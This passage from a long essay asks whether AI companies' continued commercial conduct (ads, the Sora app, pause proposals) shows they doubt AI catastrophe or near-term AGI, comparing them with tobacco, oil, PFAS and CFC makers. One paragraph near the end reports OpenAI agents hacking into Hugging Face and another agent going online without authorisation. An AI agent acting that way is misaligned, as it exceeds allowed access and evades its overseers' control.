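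Jones did not mean these figures as a guide to whether to shut AI down, and they are very sensitive to his assumptions. In a simpler version of the model with γ = 1, the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction if AI carries a 1% risk each year, but should stop immediately if the annual risk is 2%. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would disagree.

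More importantly, the table compares AI now with no AI at all, but the world could also wait. In Jones's example, halving the death rate saves about 0.5% of the population each year, so a year's delay causes about as many expected deaths as half a percentage point of extinction risk. If a universal pause could cut the risk from 20.5% to 2%, it would be worth waiting up to 37 years on this crude count, which covers only people alive today and ignores income. The hope of great benefits can therefore explain why a worried leader would not abandon AI for good, but it is a poor reason to oppose a slowdown that included everyone.

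### Careful developers and the people who stay

Some leaders think their own company makes a catastrophe less likely. Δp is then negative, and worrying about catastrophe gives them a reason to continue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as the reason for founding Anthropic. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practice, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose lead also accelerates the field.

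Mowshowitz doubts that this is a good trade, since it encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build it safely. That belief is convenient for the head of an AI company, but it can still be sincere, and people who hold it will not stop out of fear.

The leaders of AI companies are also not a random sample of people who have thought about AI. Suppose that 1,000 people capable of running a frontier developer think AI might cause a catastrophe and 1,000 do not, and that nine in ten of the worried ones refuse to work on it. That leaves 1,100 people, of whom 100 are worried but carry on anyway. Newport may therefore be right about what most worried people would do and still be wrong about the ones who run AI companies. Selection also makes the industry look less worried than the group it drew from, because half of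 the original group were worried but only about 9% of those who stayed are.

Something similar happens to whole companies, since one that stopped in 2023 would not be a frontier developer in 2026. If five companies could build frontier AI, and each independently had an 80% chance of stopping if it were worried, the chance that all five stopped would be only 33%. Otherwise, at least one would carry on, and the public would ask why that company had not stopped.

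### Do these explanations excuse everything?

These explanations are meant to show only that a worried company would probably continue, which would make continuing weak evidence in either direction. Together, they make a value of P(C|B) around 0.9 more plausible than one around 0.2. If someone offers the companies' persistence as a sign of good faith, it is fair to object that the explanations seem to excuse anything the companies do, since selling can be explained as racing, leading as being careful, and hurrying as concern for the sick.

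A company's conduct may fit one explanation for continuing despite the danger better than another. A company that continues only because its rivals would continue should welcome a rule that stops everyone, while one that ignores other people's losses should resist the rule unless it expects to profit from it.

The leader with the 20% estimate has a particularly strong reason to want a general halt, because stopping alone lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, while a universal stop lowers it by 18.5. If staying in business let this leader raise the chance of a universal stop by even 2.7 percentage points, that would offset the risk added by continuing. So Newport's demand that a sincere company try to stop every other laboratory holds up better as a prediction than his demand that it stop by itself. Anyone judging a company's sincerity should look at what it asks governments to impose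 on the whole industry.

### What the developers have asked for

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

A month later, in February 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote its safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version set out the precautions that more capable models would require and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's main justification for the change was that the risk depends on what all developers do. A worried company in a race would say this, but so could a company that found its old promise inconvenient.

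From June the requests to governments became more specific. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, becoming the first frontier developer to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jack Clark, one of its founders, told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). A week later the company asked Congress for compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models and for legal authority to block deployments that pose catastrophic risks. In July Altman said he had discussed the need to pace development with the White House, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter. The letter asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, but not for a slowdown itself.

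Amodei's September essay proposed that independent evaluators work inside every frontier developer with employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised the same and agreed that progress needs to be paced, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support. The governments that would have to enforce any agreement were less keen. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

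On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which reports the essay and the hostile reactions to it, Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks and suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, by contrast, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

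An unworried company would have little reason to delay its next model for the sake of alignment, so this conduct is better evidence of worry than of indifference. But none of it is a request to halt. Amodei wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in November that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does expect slowing down to help, and argued in September that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, pacing would achieve much of what a halt would.

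In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed Amodei proposes to regulate, and objects to letting the industry police itself. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. In January Amodei seemed to think that at least a temporary one would be. When he called a pause "undesirable" in November, he may have meant only one that left out China. Mowshowitz reads part of the objection that way, but he suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause in any case. If so, competition cannot be the whole reason Anthropic continues, and its conduct depends heavily on Amodei's confidence that it can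 build AI safely.

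## What other industries did when their products were dangerous

In 1960 cigarette manufacturers saw a danger in their product, yet they advertised everywhere, competed for customers and traded on the stock exchange. A smoker could have wrongly concluded that they saw no danger, by assuming that a company would not behave that way if it thought its product was killing people. Many people now reason the same way about AI.

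We can't tell from one case how often it is wrong to infer that a product is safe because a company keeps selling it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies keep selling when a danger is real, compared with how often they do when it is not. There are past cases of both kinds, and in some of them lawsuits and leaks have revealed what the company knew at the time.

### Companies that knew and carried on

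The evidence about cigarettes is unusually good because the US government sued the manufacturers in 1999. After a trial of about nine months with 84 witnesses, the federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired to deceive the public. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (Kessler, 2006) found that by 1953 the companies saw a need to act together in response to the mounting evidence against smoking. In internal documents written before 1964, they acknowledged growing evidence that smoking causes serious harm, though scientists did not reach a consensus until the US Surgeon General's report in 1964.

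In public, the tobacco companies denied the link between smoking and disease. In December 1965 their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, told newspapers that it was still an "open question" whether smoking causes disease. Judge Kessler concluded that the companies had known many of the facts for at least 50 years (introduction to her opinion, reprinted in Clear The Air, *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris*, 2006). She wrote that they had sold a lethal product "with zeal, with deception" (quoted in CNNMoney, 2006). In 2009 an appeals court upheld the liability of every defendant except two industry bodies that no longer existed (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA*).

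In 2015 journalists discovered memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its fuels could warm the planet, with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* cites other documents that show similar knowledge at the main US oil and gas trade association in the 1950s, in the coal industry in the 1960s, and at the oil company Total, General Motors and Ford in the 1970s.

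Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes then compared Exxon's projections with the temperatures that followed. They reported in a conference summary (2023) that most of the projections were accurate and at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. Exxon also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age. However, Supran, quoted in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew decades* (2023), says that in public the company exaggerated the uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when warming would be measurable. ExxonMobil has maintained that its critics' accusations are false.

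Oil is probably the most like AI of these cases. The product brings great benefits, the worst harm lies in the future, and a company that left the business would mostly have handed its customers to rivals. In 1985, an outsider could have learned a lot about the climate from Exxon's research, but almost nothing from the fact that it kept selling petrol.

The third case is PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water and barely break down. The two main US manufacturers were 3M and DuPont, the maker of Teflon. For *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read 39 internal documents dating from 1961 to 2006, which the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. By 1970 the companies knew that PFAS were "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". The public did not have firm evidence of harm to people from PFOA, one of the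 best-known PFAS, until 2011, when a scientific panel created by a legal settlement linked it to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and other illnesses.

Gaber and colleagues put the delay at forty years in their summary, but in their results they say only that industry studies showed harm at least 21 years before public ones did. The companies did publish some of what they found. In 1980 the medical director of 3M reported that its plant workers had elevated levels of PFAS in their blood, and concluded that this had not made anyone ill. But Gaber and colleagues also found that the industry suppressed unfavourable studies. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a later review, describes how little the companies did with what they learned, including DuPont's early discovery that PFAS could contaminate drinking water near one of its plants.

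Carrying on with PFOA was also profitable for DuPont, which was taking in about $1 billion a year from it by 2005. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused DuPont of failing to report what it knew, and the company settled for $16.45 million. This was the largest civil penalty obtained under US environmental law at the time, but less than 2% of one year's revenue from the chemical. US manufacturers phased out PFOS, a close relative of PFOA, in 2002 and PFOA by the end of 2015.

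In all three industries, the argument from commercial conduct would have failed at its first step, because the companies carried on despite having good information about the danger.

### False alarms

If warnings about new products are usually exaggerated, as many people think, then the companies that ignored them were usually right, and the three cases above are exceptions. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested part of this idea in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged cases of governments regulating a risk that did not exist.

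They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not there. Only four of the 88 passed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list all the cases:

| What the alleged false alarm turned out to be | Cases |
|---|---|
| Scientists still disagree or lack data | 32 |
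| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government ever acted on the alarm | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the danger | 7 |
| Avoiding the risk could create another one | 6 |
| A genuine false alarm | 4 |

The 28 real risks include global warming, ozone depletion, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, all of which someone had cited in print as examples of needless fear.

Cox (2007) disputes this count in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks real. For example, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Using such criteria, they could have classified a nonexistent risk as real, which would help explain why they confirmed so few false alarms. If Cox is right, an unknown number of the 28 belong among the undecided cases or the false alarms. The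 study therefore does not show that only 5% of warnings are false, though it does show that establishing that something was a false alarm is much harder than calling it one.

Two of the four remaining cases did not involve a company's product. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in 1971 its agriculture department prepared for a crop disease that did much less damage than the department feared. The other two cases are food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation and is safe for consumers, and the sweetener saccharin.

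In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin because it had caused bladder cancer in rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Later research indicated that saccharin causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people, and Congress removed the label requirement in 2000. Hansen and Tickner still defend the label, because nobody in 1977 could have known that rats were a special case. The manufacturers could not have known it either, so although they were right that saccharin was safe, their decision to keep selling it was not evidence that they knew something others didn't.

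The 11 alarms on which no government acted also help show whether continued sales are evidence that a product is safe. They include claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Companies rightly kept selling coffee and vaccines. Many other safe products never alarmed anybody, and companies nearly always keep selling a product when it is safe.

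However, companies sometimes withdraw a product that has not been shown to be harmful. Another of the 11 alarms concerned Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 because of the cost of defending lawsuits over birth defects, although the evidence did not show that the drug caused them.

### Stopping

The best-known case of researchers voluntarily stopping their work is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from tumour viruses. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 about 150 people at a meeting at Asilomar in California agreed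 that most of the work could resume under containment rules, with the strictest precautions for the riskiest experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them, as experience showed the early fears were exaggerated.

The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was easy to accept. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most of them depended on public money, and the pause lasted only about seven months. There was also almost nothing to sell, and Genentech, the company that did most to turn the technique into a business, was not founded until 1976. Paul Berg, who led the call for the pause, later wrote that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this kind of agreement.

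DuPont's exit from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows what it took to stop an established business. DuPont was the largest manufacturer of these chemicals, which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs threatened health.

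DuPont took thirteen years to keep that promise. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs. In early March 1988 DuPont's chief executive was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out.

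By then DuPont had good commercial reasons to leave the CFC business. The treaty also bound its rivals, so they could not take over its customers. DuPont was well placed to sell the substitutes, and CFCs made up only a small part of its sales. But it changed its mind so soon after the panel's report that the evidence probably mattered too.

Anthropic's promise to stop if it comes to believe that developers cannot build AI safely is much like DuPont's. In both cases the company itself decides when the evidence is strong enough.

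DuPont was still making money from PFOA while it phased out CFCs, so the company's character explains little of the difference between the two cases. Outside scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and governments had signed a treaty, whereas most of what anyone knew about PFOA was in the companies' own files.

### How well selling separates the two kinds of danger

The table lists these cases together and adds Merck's withdrawal of its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial linked the drug to heart attacks and strokes. Critics said the company had received earlier warnings.

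| | Kept selling | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger real** | Cigarettes; oil and coal; PFOA until 2015; CFCs until the phase-out | CFCs after the phase-out; Vioxx (2004) |
| **Danger unreal or exaggerated** | Saccharin; coffee; the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine | Bendectin (1983); some recombinant DNA experiments (1974–75) |

Both rows include companies that kept selling and people who stopped. CFCs appear twice in the top row because DuPont sold them for nearly fourteen years after the first warning. Anyone who judged the danger by DuPont's conduct in 1980 would have got it wrong, and would have seen the right answer only after scientists had settled the question by measurement.

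These cases can't be used to estimate how often companies keep selling a product they know is dangerous, because they aren't a random sample. People know about cigarettes and PFAS because the companies carried on for decades, caused enormous harm and then had to hand over their files in court. When a company notices a danger early and quietly drops the product, there are no victims and no trial, so the top row surely leaves out many companies that stopped. It probably also leaves out some that carried on and were never sued.

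Companies nearly always keep selling safe products, so the likelihood ratio of selling, for danger versus safety, is roughly the share of companies with dangerous products that keep selling them. If half of them do, seeing a company sell its product lowers a 10% probability of danger to 5.3%. If one in ten does, the probability falls to 1.1%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require fewer than one in a hundred to keep selling. That would mean that for every company that kept selling cigarettes, oil or PFOA, more than a hundred others discovered a comparable danger and gave up the product.

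The drug industry is the most likely place to find many companies giving up dangerous products, because they regularly abandon drugs when trials reveal harmful side effects. But the law requires those trials before a drug goes on sale, regulators refuse drugs that fail them, and injured patients can sue. A drug company that stops is responding to rules that AI companies mostly do not face. The US does not generally require a regulator to approve a new AI model before its release.

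The cases in the right-hand column all had something that made stopping easier or continuing harder. The DNA researchers stopped together and had little money at stake. DuPont had substitutes and a treaty, Merck had to reckon with regulators and patients, and the maker of Bendectin faced lawsuits. Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few manufacturers, which should make an agreement easier. But AI is Anthropic's and OpenAI's entire business, neither has a substitute to sell, and governments have not agreed on any limits. Judging by these cases, one would expect the two companies to continue whether or not the danger is real.

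### Where the comparison is weak

None of these products threatened to kill everyone. An oil executive could expect to die before the worst of the warming, and a cigarette executive could avoid the harm by not smoking. The head of an AI company who believes Hubinger's estimate expects to share the danger with everyone else, perhaps within a decade. That should make a worried leader more likely to stop than the tobacco executives were, and it is the best reason to give the historical record less weight. It is hard to say how much less, because leaders who expect rivals to carry on would not escape the danger by stopping.

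The evidence also differs in quality. By the 1950s tobacco companies had studies of actual smokers. Exxon had forecasts of warming, but they rested on well-understood physics. AI companies have nothing comparable for superintelligence, so worried leaders can more easily carry on by persuading themselves that the danger will not arrive or that they will manage it.

Tobacco, oil and chemical companies mostly hid or denied the dangers of their products, while some AI companies announce theirs. A sceptic could argue that real dangers make an industry secretive, so an industry that talks openly about killing everyone cannot believe what it is saying. But companies also deny dangers that are not real. Hansen and Tickner describe how some industries automatically send friendly experts to the media as a first defence, whether or not the risk exists. If companies usually deny a danger whether or not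 it is real, then a company's openness about a danger is poor evidence that the danger is false.

A few companies have admitted that their product was dangerous and kept selling it. In 1997 the cigarette maker Liggett broke with the rest of the industry and acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, but it went on making cigarettes. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that in 2006 Kessler held the other manufacturers liable but not Liggett. The other companies eventually had to publish the truth as well. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that their court-ordered statements ran as advertisements in 2017 and 2018, and that about 200,000 shops selling cigarettes had to display them between October 2023 and June 2025.

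Liggett made its admission as part of a legal settlement, and a court forced the other cigarette companies to make theirs, whereas Anthropic began warning about AI without any such order. A smoker who believes the warning label has a reason to stop buying cigarettes, but Hubinger fears later AI systems, so a subscriber who believes him has no reason to give up this year's Claude. An AI company therefore loses fewer sales by being candid than a cigarette company would have lost in 1960, and has less to gain from hiding what it believes.

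## Do advertising and ordinary products show that powerful AI is far off?

Hubinger and Coxon fear future AI systems, so it matters a great deal how soon those systems will come. Someone could accept that the insiders are sincere and that superintelligence would be dangerous, but still conclude from what the companies sell that they don't expect it soon. This argument about timing has an advantage over the one about danger because it does not depend on the companies having a conscience. Even a wholly cynical company would presumably neglect small profits if it expected to own the most valuable technology in history within a year or two.

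### The Sora app and ChatGPT's advertisements

OpenAI released a social video app called Sora on 30 September 2025, alongside the video model described in its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users could generate short videos from written descriptions and scroll through other people's in a feed like TikTok's. Newport's *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* took the app as a sign that the company had lowered its expectations. Altman had recently compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test. But Newport argued that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy "wouldn't be seeking to make a quick buck selling ads" beside fake videos of historical figures wrestling, and that Altman wouldn't be considering a version of ChatGPT that wrote erotica for adults. Newport concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars hoping to build a world-changing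 invention, then realised that the result was impressive but could not change the world all at once.

In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Demis Hassabis at Davos. Kantrowitz repeated a joke from social media that a company whose business model is advertising must be nowhere near AGI. According to the transcript, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz 2026), Hassabis answered that "those are tells" and that actions speak louder than words. If AGI was around the corner, as Altman and others claimed, he asked, "why would you bother with ads then?"

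Hassabis competes with OpenAI, and he called this a reasonable question rather than proof. In the same week he suggested another answer: "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue," according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026).

The idea that AI companies were becoming ordinary predates Sora. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, that OpenAI seemed to be turning from a research laboratory focused on a speculative future into something like a regular product company, a change they welcomed. They expected AI's large economic effects to take a decade or more, but mainly because developers still had to overcome obstacles such as cost, unreliability and privacy, which are evidence about the technology itself.

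Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for iPhone and eight months to release one for Android. If chasing ordinary revenue shows that powerful AI is far off, then neglecting it in 2023 should have shown that powerful AI was near. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't draw that conclusion, and thought the developers had misunderstood their market. Companies can neglect products or invest heavily in them for reasons unrelated to AGI.

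### Paying for the next model

The simplest reason a company that expects AGI would sell products is that building AGI is expensive. In October 2025, users on X mocked Sam Altman for launching Sora while seeking trillions of dollars to cure diseases. He replied that OpenAI mostly needed the money to build AI that can do science. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment* quotes him as saying that "almost all of our research effort" went towards AGI, and that products were a way to please people and perhaps help pay for computing. He added that when ChatGPT launched in 2022, people had also asked what it was for and where the AGI was.

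ChatGPT did go on to pay for much larger models, so he had a point. But advertising has brought in too little so far to be what keeps the research going. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the chief financial officer's figure of $3 billion a year for the days after Cyber Monday, a peak in the shopping year. The rate before the holidays was $2 billion. Even the higher rate comes to about $750 million a quarter, while OpenAI's operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was $12.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*.

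Advertising makes more sense as something to show investors. A leader who expects superintelligence has to raise money from people who may not, and who can check sales every quarter but can't check a promise about 2028. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* says the advertising platform opened in February 2026 and had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August. That growth is persuasive even if the sums are still small. ChatGPT is also an obvious place for advertisements, because more than a billion people use it every week and, as OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) points out, advertising helps pay for the free version.

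This explanation could cover almost any way of making money, so it is more convincing if companies that need money less are slower to advertise. That was the case in January 2026. Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* reports that Google had no plans for advertisements in its Gemini assistant and that Hassabis felt no "immediate pressure" to add them. Google already earns enormous sums from search advertisements. Hassabis also expected AGI later than his counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of whom thought it could come in 2026 or 2027. So the company whose AI chief had the longer timeline had no advertisements in its assistant, the reverse of what his "tells" would predict. Two companies are a tiny sample, but how much each needed the money easily explains the difference.

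### How much doubt does a side business reveal?

A company that is unsure when AGI will arrive also has reason to prepare for a decade of slow progress, when a company without ordinary revenue may lose to one that has it. If superintelligence comes soon instead, the effort spent on advertising will have been wasted, but that will matter little.

Newport could reply that this concedes his point, since a company hedges only if it has real doubts about timing. That is correct, and it counts against anyone who presents the arrival of AGI on a particular date as settled. But the doubt can be small. Let q be the probability that a leader gives to AGI arriving so soon that an advertising business would be worthless, V the value of that business if AGI comes later, and k the cost of building it. The leader should go ahead if

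(1 − q) × V > k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advertising business costs $0.5 billion to build and would be worth $10 billion if AI progress is slow over the next decade, but nothing if AGI arrives within a few years. Building it is worthwhile unless the chance of AGI within a few years is above 95%. A leader who is 80% sure of AGI by then would build it, and so would one who is 10% sure. An outsider who sees the advertisements can therefore infer only that the company's leader is not nearly certain that AGI will arrive within a few years.

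Even this overstates what the advertisements show, because it assumes that the business earns nothing before AGI arrives. At the December rate, OpenAI's advertising brings in $0.5 billion every two months. Someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2028 could start selling advertisements in early 2026, recover the cost and spend the profit on computing. ChatGPT's advertisements are therefore strong evidence only against the belief that AGI is a few months away.

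Sora is a better example for Newport's purposes because it was so expensive. The reply that product teams cost little beside research holds for advertisements, which OpenAI added to a service it was already running, but generating video takes a great deal of computing. BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentions reports that the company could be spending more than $15 million a day on it. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* gives an estimate of $2.1 million for everything users spent on in-app purchases over the app's lifetime, which would have covered about three and a half hours. (That leaves out what people paid for ChatGPT subscriptions in order to use it.)

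At $15 million a day, a year of Sora would cost about $5.5 billion. If Sora would also have been worth $10 billion in a slow decade, running it made sense only for a leader who put q below about 45%. So the launch was some evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not expect AGI imminently, or at least that they had not thought hard about other uses for the computing power.

However, part of the spending was arguably research. OpenAI presented the video model as a step towards AI that understands the physical world. Hassabis made a similar case for Google's video generator, telling Kantrowitz that a system able to produce realistic scenes has picked up some intuitive physics, which AGI will need in order to plan. This argument may justify building the model, but it does little to justify a feed of joke videos.

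### What happened to Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the Sora app, and switched it off on 26 April. Downloads had peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fallen to 1.1 million in February. The closure ended a deal in which Disney was to invest $1 billion and license its characters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI dropped Sora because it used too much computing.

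Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the decision more fully in an interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The company had prioritised two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and did not have enough computing even for those. Sora belonged to a different line of models from the GPT series, and developing both was too hard. Brockman said that the long debate about how far text models can go was over, and that "it is going to go to AGI". A smaller Sora research programme would continue for robotics.

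If launching Sora, an expensive side product, was a sign that OpenAI had lost faith in AGI, then closing it to concentrate on the models that OpenAI expects to become AGI should be a sign that the company's faith had returned. Newport wrote at the time that whether the app lasted was "somewhat beside the point" and that the release was what mattered. But anyone who treats the release as evidence has to treat the closure as evidence too. Both are weak evidence, because OpenAI had good business reasons for each. Sora was losing users and money, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) describes the closure as part of a wider effort to drop "side quests" before a stock market listing built on business customers. It adds that OpenAI was discussing a plan in October to let a film start-up use the model.

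Newport's essay ended by claiming that Altman was "betting his company" on selling advertisements alongside AI-generated rubbish and pornography. That claim has not held up, since OpenAI abandoned the video app within seven months and advertising, even at the December rate, brings in only a small part of its revenue. Newport's more modest claim, that the models of 2025 could not transform the world all at once, looks better, because the economy at the end of 2026 is still recognisably the same.

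### What happened to Hassabis's estimate

Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. By late May he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He said this reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also said the coming year of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would be "a little bit like a practice run". In the autumn he said AGI was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

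Over the same months Google moved towards putting advertisements in Gemini. Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini* reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice-president, said the company was "not ruling them out". In December Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, described a Google DeepMind job listing that revealed plans for advertisements based on users' conversations. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, says Google wants to make up for slower growth in its existing advertising business.

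The estimate that Hassabis, Google's AI chief, gave for the time until AGI had shrunk by more than half, yet the test he proposed in January would have led an outsider watching Google to conclude that he now thought AGI was further away. He may have had little say over advertisements, since Google is large and he recently moved from running DeepMind to being its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. But this is a general weakness of the inference, because the people who decide whether to sell advertisements are often not the people whose beliefs about AGI an outsider wants to know.

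His estimates also give reason for caution about the second link, from what leaders believe to what will happen. The range he gave in January does not overlap with the one he gave in the autumn, so at least one of them is wrong.

### What AI could do by the end of 2026

OpenAI's release of the Sora app did not mean that AI progress was levelling off. On 6 October 2026, just over a year after the release, OpenAI published an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version that a computer can check line by line. The conjecture, which had been one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science, implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts the result, and Dana Moshkovitz,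 who had worked on the problem for years, says that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

This does not prove that superintelligence is near. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a machine can check whether a proof is right, and few other kinds of work offer such a clear test. Hassabis told Kantrowitz in January that AGI would need the full range of human abilities, including coming up with a breakthrough conjecture, which he considers much harder than proving one. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April he still thought AI lacked continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. In the autumn OpenAI scrapped an upgrade to its best model because it often ignored instructions, according to Gulf News. Progress in 2026 has been fast enough to make short timelines more plausible than they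 were when Newport wrote, but how much more plausible depends on judgments about these gaps, which the advertisements do not inform.

### If powerful AI were far off

Even if advertising and ordinary products did show that AGI was five to ten years away, that would not mean there was little to worry about. Hassabis believed AGI was that far off when he asked why anyone would bother with advertisements, yet he told Axios the same week that institutions, governments and businesses were not ready for it, and that more autonomous systems would bring far greater risks than the ones companies were then managing. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the next decade, which covers most of Hassabis's January range.

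A later arrival date lowers the risk over a given period, but only somewhat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever it arrives. If the chance that it arrives by 2036 is 90%, the risk by that year is 9%. If evidence from the companies' conduct lowered the chance of arrival to 60%, the risk by 2036 would be 6%, but much of the difference would be risk postponed to later years. Delay helps more if people use the time to make the technology safer, as Amodei hopes. It would remove the danger only if they solved the safety problem in the meantime or decided never to build superintelligence.

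Some of the danger from AI does not depend on AGI. For example, misusing AI to design a biological weapon does not require superintelligence. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that another agent went onto the internet without authorisation in September, after which the company suspended part of its training. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they happened while OpenAI was selling advertisements.

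## Are the companies' warnings marketing?

Many people who work at AI companies say they see danger in AI. Anyone who infers from the companies' sales that these people see no danger has to explain why they say this. The usual explanation is that the warnings are also a sales technique. If that is right, the warnings are consistent with the sales, and neither is a sign of fear.

### What the insiders have said

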